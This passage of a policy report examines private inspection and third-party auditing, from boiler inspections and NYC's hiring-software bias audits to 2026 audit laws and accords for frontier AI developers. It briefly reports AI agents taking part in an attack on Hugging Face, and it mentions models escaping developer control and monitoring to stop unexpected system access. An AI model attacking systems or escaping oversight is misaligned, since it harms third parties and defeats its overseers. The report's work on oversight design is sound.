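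The FCC did much better on speed and volume. Between 2000 and 2011, applications to approve radio equipment rose from 3,168 to 13,645 a year, while about seven to ten employees oversaw the work throughout. Approvals that had taken 30 to 90 days in the late 1990s often took only a few days. But these figures don't measure accuracy, and the agency has since had to deal with copied test data.

Companies may also ignore a private scheme if it is voluntary. The FDA let about 8,000 medical device manufacturers hire approved inspectors, and in eight years those inspectors carried out only 80 inspections on their own. Manufacturers had to pay for a private inspection, while the FDA's were free. A private inspection might also lead to a second visit from the FDA, which did not regard the private reports as sufficient evidence for enforcement.

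The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered private verification of companies' greenhouse gas reports and decided against it. It would have had to accredit the verifiers and screen them for conflicts of interest, and verification could have added three to six months. The EPA would still have had to check the results for consistency. It chose to run automated checks on all the data itself and visit some facilities. A regulator that receives its evidence as data should consider this approach first.

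McAllister advises agencies to delegate when inspectors can apply an objective standard and already have experience with it. Where preventing a particular outcome is paramount, she thinks the agency should keep full control. The advice is sensible but, as she recognises, hard to follow, because Congress created several of the riskiest programmes to make up for inspections the agencies could not do themselves.

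### Whether delegation drains expertise

Critics of delegation argue that a regulator gradually loses the knowledge it needs to supervise. Its experienced inspectors retire, and their replacements have read many reports but inspected very little. Eventually the regulator may have to ask the firms it supervises what a good inspection looks like, and it can no longer take the work back if those firms fail.

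American aviation partly supports this objection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises outside organisations to approve aircraft designs and parts on its behalf. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), a government audit, found that the agency had no comprehensive way to determine how many staff it needed to supervise them. In fiscal year 2014, the FAA oversaw only 4% of the people doing this work at component suppliers. Its *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* describes adding certification engineers and specialists in industrial and systems engineering, partly to improve this supervision.

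The agency evidently needed more expertise, but this does not prove that delegation had caused the shortage. Agencies also lose knowledge when they do the work themselves. Behm (2026) told Congress that turnover among the FAA managers who directly supervised the airline SkyWest had led to a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed the correction of violations.

A regulator can keep its staff in practice by reserving some inspections for them. In 2011 the FCC still processed 218 applications itself, mostly for new technology. Since 1999, state employees in Illinois have had to carry out every first inspection of a boiler or pressure vessel, according to the State Fire Marshal's *Inspection Request* form. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Boiler Safety at a Glance* lists 14 deputy inspectors who mainly examine uninsured boilers. Five members of the Texas boiler staff are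 also qualified to lead audits of the companies that make or repair boilers.

Arizona has gone further than these states. Private agencies have carried out all its boiler inspections for certificates since July 2017, according to the Industrial Commission of Arizona's *Boiler Safety*. A useful test would give state staff in Arizona and Illinois the same inspection reports, some with serious mistakes, and compare how many of the mistakes each group caught. The objection is plausible, but without such a test nobody knows how quickly expertise disappears or how much practice preserves it.

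### Five jobs the regulator has to keep

A private inspector knows its own clients, but only the regulator has a reason to maintain a complete register. The *Florida Statutes* require the chief boiler inspector to keep one for boilers in places of public assembly. Auditors for the Virginia Office of the State Inspector General recommended requiring owners to register a boiler and have it inspected before installing it. Illinois is supposed to learn about new boilers from its own first inspections, but its lists were still unreliable, so someone also has to record what happens to boilers after that inspection.

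Fines can make private parties help with this work. The *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) allow the state to penalise an insurer over notices, reports and inspections that fell due while its policy was in force. Texas recently adopted a late fee for both the owner and the inspection agency. It starts at $25 a day and reaches $100 a day after 60 days, and the total for an inspection 90 days overdue is $5,250. A clerk with an accurate database can impose such a fee without technical knowledge of boilers.

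The second job is setting the standard. A private committee can write it, but the regulator must decide whether to adopt it and when it needs to change. Mendelson points out in *The Need for Better Design of Blended Governance* that private bodies can make policy openly, by writing standards that agencies adopt, or implicitly, by verifying compliance. If a rule requires "adequate" protection, for example, the inspector decides how much is enough. The regulator can limit this discretion by collecting disputed cases and publishing its answers.

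A small regulator should also specify what an inspection must include. The *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* exempt an insured boiler from official inspection only if the insurer's inspectors hold certificates of competence, visit at least once a year and give the owner a written list of violations. The yearly minimum prevents inspectors from competing by visiting less often.

The third task is re-inspection. Outsiders can make the visits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but the regulator should choose the sample and receive the results directly. It also needs a legal right of access. Some shrimp producers would not let FDA staff accompany the private auditors, and the agency concluded that it should consider making such access a condition of the programme. The EPA asked to see the peer reviews of accreditation bodies, but dropped the request because the international standard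 made those reviews confidential. It still insisted on seeing the bodies' assessments of laboratories.

The regulator must also be able to remove a bad inspector, and removal can take years. In 2005 an investment firm that owned 32% of an electrical equipment maker became the majority owner of Curtis-Straus, a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the workplace safety agency. OSHA raised the conflict of interest in 2007, in 2011 published a preliminary decision not to renew the laboratory's recognition, and had still not made a final decision in 2013. A power to suspend an inspector quickly during the case would reduce the danger from such delays, though a regulator with few inspectors to choose from may hesitate to use it.

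Enforcement figures from Texas are also uneven. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Boilers and Boiler Safety* (2024) reports that penalties in boiler cases averaged about $108,000 per order in fiscal year 2024, but that the state did not suspend or revoke any licences in those cases. The 2025 edition lists nine closed cases, which took an average of 499 days and led to no disciplinary action. The figures do not separate cases about inspectors from cases about owners.

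Finally, someone independent must investigate accidents, because a boiler's owner and the inspector who passed it each have a reason to blame the other. Texas investigates boiler accidents itself. A smaller regulator could leave the technical work to a public body like the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, but it would still have to supply the records and act on the findings. The regulator should also investigate serious complaints, since outsiders prompted most of the CPSC's investigations of laboratories.

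### How much re-inspection is enough

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real industry. As before, an inspector who cares only about money weighs the gain from a false pass, *G*, against the loss if caught, *L*. The chance of getting caught now has two parts: the share of work that the regulator re-inspects, *r*, and the chance that a re-inspection finds the error, *d*. On average, a false pass pays if

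*G* > *r* × *d* × *L*.

If *G* is $100,000, the loss needed to deter the inspector depends heavily on the other two numbers.

| Re-inspection rate (*r*) | Chance of finding the error (*d*) | Chance of getting caught | Loss (*L*) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | $4 million |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | $2.5 million |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | $1 million |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | $625,000 |

A small inspection firm may not have $4 million to lose, so threatening it with a larger fine would achieve nothing. The regulator would have to re-inspect more often or more skilfully. In this formula, missing half the errors weakens deterrence as much as re-inspecting half as often. When an inspector gains little from each false pass, a low re-inspection rate can be enough. If a false pass gains an inspector $500, and the regulator re-inspects 2% of the work and finds half the errors, a loss of just over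 $50,000 would deter it.

Repeated cheating complicates the calculation, because an inspector can lose its approval only once. In the first row of the table, an inspector who gives 20 false passes gains $2 million and has about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. The loss would have to exceed about $5 million to deter all 20. A regulator that finds one false pass should therefore check the inspector's other work and increase the penalty for each further case.

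Re-inspecting a random sample of passes also lets the regulator estimate how common false passes are. Suppose it re-inspects 60 passes and finds no false ones. If 5% of all passes were false, the probability of that result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the regulator would need 299 clean results in a row.

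This assumes that the re-inspector recognises every false pass. If re-inspectors catch only half of them, 60 clean results show only that the false-pass rate is below about 10%. The regulator can estimate how many its re-inspectors miss by sending two of them separately to the same sites, or by giving them equipment with known faults.

Re-inspecting a sample need not take much work. Private inspectors in Texas made about 18,000 boiler inspections in fiscal year 2012. Re-inspecting 2% of them would have meant 360 visits, or 120 working days for one inspector making three a day. Virginia recorded 52,948 boiler and pressure vessel inspections in the 18 months to December 2023, including those by its own staff. At the same pace, re-inspecting 2% of a year's total would take about 235 working days. That is roughly one full-time job, and nearly half the programme's posts were already vacant.

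## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to get an independent bias audit of certain software before using it to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The laws on audits of frontier AI developers are too new to have a comparable record.

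Few employers have published an audit. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and the city keeps no register of those it does. For two years the city department that enforces the law mostly waited for complaints, and it received two. Some of the published audits also seem to have had faults, but better auditors still could not have examined software that employers never submitted.

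### Which software the law covers

The city enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021. It applies to programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to rate or sort job candidates, if they "substantially" assist or replace human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote rules under which a program meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

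Suppose two banks use the same program to score applicants out of 100. The first interviews everyone who scores above 70. The second shows the scores to a recruiter, who gives more weight to experience. The law covers the first bank but probably not the second, although a low score may hurt an applicant at either. An outsider could not tell the two apart without knowing how the recruiter makes decisions. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, notes that employers can stay outside the law by making sure human managers play the predominant role.

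The law covers the screening of applicants for a particular job, but not searches of a résumé bank or invitations to apply, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must make sure an audit takes place. The company that sells the software has no such duty, even though it usually knows far more about how the software works.

### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

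The auditor has to compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose a program screens 500 men and 400 women and advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so it is 1 for men and 0.75 (30% ÷ 40%) for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

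American employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The women's ratio in this example is below 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to do anything about a low one, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor normally uses records of the software's past decisions. An employer can rely on an audit that pools its records with those of other employers, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. For example, ten employers might each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same program. Nine of them advance 40% of both groups. The tenth advances 40% of the men and 20% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.5. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the tenth employer is allowed to publish that figure.

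Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Because the cutoff is a percentage, an auditor could omit a group of 199 among 10,000 applicants, even though that is enough people for a useful estimate. The auditor would still have to report a ratio for a group of three among 100 applicants, which is too few people for the ratio to mean much.

If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data instead, and the department has set no requirements for those data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same program and publish different ratios.

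### Who may audit, and what employers must publish

Anyone who is independent can do the audit. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, so the law lacks the accreditation that nearly every older inspection system has. An auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, since the employer or vendor hires and pays the auditor.

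The employer must get a new audit every year and publish a summary on its website that gives the ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It does not have to send the audit to the department, which keeps no central collection of audits. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

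### What Cornell students found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

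The sample consisted mainly of employers that hired Cornell graduates or offered popular internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the share a little. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

A missing audit or notice did not prove a violation. The employer might not have used such software, might have decided that the law did not cover the way it used it, or might have posted the audit where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others were required to. When they had Consumer Reports email the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not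 apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell short of that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

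Employers had a good reason to keep a bad audit result private, because an applicant could use it in a lawsuit. The largest fine for one continuing violation would be $547,500 a year. For an employer that thought it had a 1% chance of paying that, the expected fine would be $5,475, far less than the cost of defending a discrimination case. Stricter auditors might have led to fewer published audits, because they would have found more results that employers wanted to hide.

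More audits appeared later. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Many had gaps in the demographic data, and some relied on test data or used a measure that did not match how employers used the tool. It was also difficult to find the audits and extract the numbers. A central collection in a standard format would have made both tasks much easier.

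### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to an IT company's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. To test the city's hotline, the state's auditors made 12 calls about the law, and operators routed only three correctly. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

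The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one possible violation, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law.

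If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. Reviewing all 32 companies with that detection rate would deter violations about as well as having an expert review two of them.

The department had access to expertise, but its reviewers did not use it. They neither used the department's workbook for reviewing audits nor consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. Failure to use available expertise is a less familiar problem than a shortage of specialists, and it costs less to fix.

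The 32 companies were also an odd group to check, because the department took them from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. All of them had therefore done at least part of what the law required. An employer that ignored the law completely would not have been on the lists.

### The city's response and the new commissioner

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises employers on these audits. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the city's technologists, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

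The department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state had found. It blamed limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it was unlikely to have such evidence, because it had checked only employers that had published audits and most of the test calls had never reached it.

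Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, after the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department should now be better able to judge a bias audit, but its new staff also have to police hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices.

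New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. If the study counts the employers that use them, the city will have a first estimate of how many audits there should be.

### What better auditors could not have fixed

Better auditors could have prevented some of the faults in the published audits, such as poor methods. But they could have done nothing about employers that decided the law did not apply to them, because those employers had no reason to hire an auditor.

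A register would help here. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to register with the state, and according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), their compliance could be assessed only because of that requirement. Compliance was still poor, so a register mainly lets a regulator see the problem. It also has to be complete, which has been difficult even for boilers. CNY News' *State Comptroller Finds Department of Labor Failed to Collect $3.8 Million* reports that New York State's boiler unit lacked a full record of them.

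New York City could ask every large employer, including those that consider themselves exempt, to declare whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and how much weight the scores carry. Officials could then check a sample of the claimed exemptions. A rule that covered all such software would be simpler and leave less room for dispute, but it would also require audits of programs that barely affect who gets a job.

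Better auditors also could not have made up for enforcement that depended on complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know whether a program scored their application, let alone how much the score counted. Repairing the hotline will help the few who do know. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations without a complaint. Even one employee could write to a few hundred randomly chosen employers a year and follow up on unconvincing answers.

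The metric is narrow, a problem that good auditors could have eased. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, though it would be useless for finding good workers. The required calculation also ignores age and disability, and it doesn't show why the program rejected anyone. The city's rules set only a minimum, so an auditor could examine all of these things. But an employer that pays for the audit, and may have to publish the findings, has little reason to ask for more than the law requires.

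## Audits of frontier AI developers under 2026 laws and agreements

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator can list them much more easily than New York City could list the employers that use hiring software. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require these companies to hire an independent auditor every year. California passed two laws about who may audit AI systems, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December.

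In most of these arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor, and no regulator has to recheck a sample of the auditor's work. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and California's register of auditors opens in 2029. Until then, Americans will depend mostly on voluntary agreements, some of which seem to give assessors better access than the laws will.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in early July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require developers to disclose their safety practices but not to have them audited.

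The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

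The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that day would have almost no compliance with the law to examine, though most of these companies should already have similar frameworks under California's SB 53. The audit provisions require a developer to hire an auditor each year but set no deadline for the first report.

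The developer chooses the auditor, and no state agency has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this test by hiring a few specialists as contractors. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which are well developed for checking records and internal controls but much less so for judging whether a model is dangerous.

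Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please the developer, because it wants next year's contract. The audit provisions do not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. They also set no penalty for an auditor that overlooks a violation, though it would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

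### What the Illinois auditor checks and who reads the report

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosures, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The audit mainly examines a management system. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides how dangerous a model has to be before extra safeguards apply.

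Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend two weeks before each release testing whether the model will help with biological weapons. The auditor can check the test records and who approved the release. The developer keeps its promise by testing for two weeks, even if that is too short to find the dangerous answers. A good auditor might mention the problem, but the law calls only for recommendations on how to improve compliance.

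The law lets the auditor see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published with redactions. But it does not expressly let the auditor run the models. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may forbid copying them, taking them away or taking notes. These precautions make sense for documents that would help a spy, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later.

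Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

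Officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact what they receive. The legislators apparently expected the state to hold some complete reports, because they exempted these from public records requests, but the audit provisions don't automatically entitle officials to one. A developer could black out an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, and the officials' only clue would be the developer's own description of what it removed. Sending the complete report to a few officials bound by confidentiality would have been safer.

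Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the state's law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that must be audited, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

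Illinois has solved the problem of identifying which companies need audits, which New York City failed to solve. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. It must renew the statement every year. The state will therefore have a register of these companies a year before the audits start, and officials can check it against news reports about who is training large models.

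If Illinois officials find that a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires equivalent audits and incident reports, a developer may comply with that instead of the state requirements. A purely voluntary federal agreement would not qualify, because it would not require the audits.

### How California dropped immunity for certified developers

By March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 in California offered AI developers a large incentive to have their models privately certified. Under the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against the victim's claim, except in cases of intentional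 misconduct.

The committee's analysis argued that immunity weakens a company's reasons to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Under the bill, the Attorney General could not have changed a certifier's plan for assessing models, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

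The immunity would have given developers a reason to seek certification, which was voluntary. But it would also have created a strong conflict of interest. A certificate that could defeat a $100 million claim would have been very valuable even if the certifier had barely examined the model, so developers would have wanted whichever certifier granted it most easily. The Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, but that would have punished the certifier without compensating the victim.

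Legislators weakened the reward in stages. The next version of the bill created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut with evidence. Later versions removed that presumption too. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and a stricter one would have covered safety beyond what the law required. Auditors qualified to apply the stricter standard would have been called independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

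The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the commission nor the two standards. It became law on 9 September 2026. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees several of the state's administrative departments, must now design a system for designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028 it must publish the application requirements and designation criteria, and have procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

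The statute sets a January 2028 deadline only for the requirements, criteria and procedures, so the first organisations could be designated after that date. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, instead gave it as the deadline for certifying the organisations.

An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The IVO may charge those companies a market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency can remove an IVO for misleading reports, poor documentation, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity, among other reasons.

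This is closer to accreditation than anything in the Illinois law, and the application process should give California officials some practice in judging evaluation methods. But once the agency has designated an IVO, it will learn little about particular assessments. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. It does not have to send them its assessment results, and the law does not require the agency to re-inspect any of the assessments.

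The law also says that no one has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed one of the standards the agency identifies will be relevant but not conclusive, so a developer could still cite it to argue that it had been careful. A developer might also hire an IVO to reassure customers, or because California's approval would help show that its Illinois auditor is competent. The final law is much safer than the 2025 version, but nobody knows yet how many developers will use it.

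Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797, which the governor approved in April, provides for a study of a framework for independent verification organisations, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

### California's register of AI auditors

California's other new law, AB 1405, covers a much wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluation that only measures how well a model can hack would probably fall outside this definition.

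To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a short description of its services and its standard procedures. It does not have to pass an examination or let anyone watch it work. The agency will publish the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers may still treat registration as one, since auditors must print their registration numbers on their advertisements.

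The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate a system that it designed or ran for the client. It may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. An individual auditor may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned such jobs for a year afterwards, but the final law lets an auditor apply the day after finishing. Reasonable payment from the client is not by itself a conflict of interest.

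AB 1405 usefully requires the audit report to describe its limits, including any important evidence, systems or access the auditor lacked. Readers could then tell whether the auditor found nothing wrong or was unable to look. Ciber's 16-page report on Diebold's voting software would have been much more useful with such a list. But under AB 1405 the report goes only to the audited company, so outsiders will see it only if the company releases it or another law requires publication.

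The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and employees of an audit firm can report their employer without retaliation. The agency can then remove the firm from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. The law does not require officials to look for bad audits before someone complains, and most people harmed by a bad audit will never have seen it.

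The law counts licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of managing conflicts of interest, but the board may find it harder to decide whether one has misjudged the safeguards on an AI model.

The register could also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If fees from 50 registered auditors had to cover all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which few small nonprofits could afford. But the state may set lower fees and pay the rest itself, and a register covering every kind of AI audit could attract many more than 50 firms.

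### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company would set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to check whether they were working, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

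The arrangement resembles financial auditing, where an outside firm also reports to a committee of the board. Reporting to the board can help if managers have hidden a problem from the directors. But directors have to look after the company, and they may not want the public to know about a danger that would be expensive to fix.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted several. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls, including monitoring to ensure that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they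 will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

The companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before they must have the standards that the auditor will check. This order may be practical, since finding a qualified auditor takes time. But it could also tempt a company to ask its auditor to help write the standards. The auditor would then be checking its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid in covered audits.

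The December commitments leave most of the six questions open. They do not specify the auditor's qualifications, a common standard, how much access the auditor gets, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The auditor's task is also unclear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether internal controls worked, but the December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline.

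A company that missed the deadline would break no law, but it would have to explain itself to an administration that can cause it problems. The accord will at least create demand for auditors more than a year before Illinois does. If the six companies publish their auditors' terms of engagement, legislators could learn what works before writing it into law.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

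Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than any American state has passed. In June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it proposed a law requiring frontier developers to work regularly with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its report on their risks. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's main claims. Apart from confidential information, it could generally publish what it liked, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review.

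An evaluator with these powers could object that a framework was too weak, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed it. In October Anthropic voluntarily tried something similar. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. METR writes its own reports, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

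Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is good with respect to access. People who work inside a company for months can follow up a chance remark or notice that a safety review happened after the decision it was meant to inform. A visitor reading selected documents would probably miss these things. But bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and may worry that it would lose access if it wrote a harsh report.

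OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in mid-November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that specialises in models' internal workings. Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

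The usefulness of these publication rights depends partly on why and for how long publication can be delayed. A two-week delay to fix a security hole protects the public, but a delay until after a model's release could make the warning useless. An assessor may also find nothing wrong because the problem was outside the agreed scope. Hiring four assessors reduces this risk somewhat, especially if their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another missed.

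Working at both companies should help METR recognise when one of them does something unusually badly. The overlap also shows how few organisations can do this work, so METR would be hard to replace if it fell out with either developer. A systematic mistake by METR could affect the assessment of both.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

METR had already investigated OpenAI before the November agreement, after OpenAI's AI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI for the inquiry, according to Stan's September article on SB 813. The credits went toward running a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

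METR has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. The free credits from OpenAI do not show that METR was lenient. METR could not keep them as income, and they cost OpenAI less than $400,000 if its prices include a profit. The greater danger is that a developer could limit an inquiry by limiting the credits, because an investigator who runs out after reading half the records must ask the company under investigation for more.

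The choice of model is a separate concern, because two models from one family probably share some blind spots and the second might miss what the first had done wrong. An investigator can reduce this risk by giving a sample of the records to another developer's model or to people, and comparing the findings. Using AI is still a sensible way to search a huge volume of records, and OpenAI's model may have been the best one available.

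A public fund could pay for the computing instead, but 25 inquiries at $400,000 each would cost $10 million, roughly a year's budget for CAISSI. A levy on all frontier developers would spread the cost and prevent any single company from controlling an inquiry into its own conduct. A cheaper option would be to require a developer to supply whatever computing the investigator reasonably needs after an incident.

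### Outside assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to test how they respond to attacks. Developers may use their own staff for this and do not have to hire an outside auditor.

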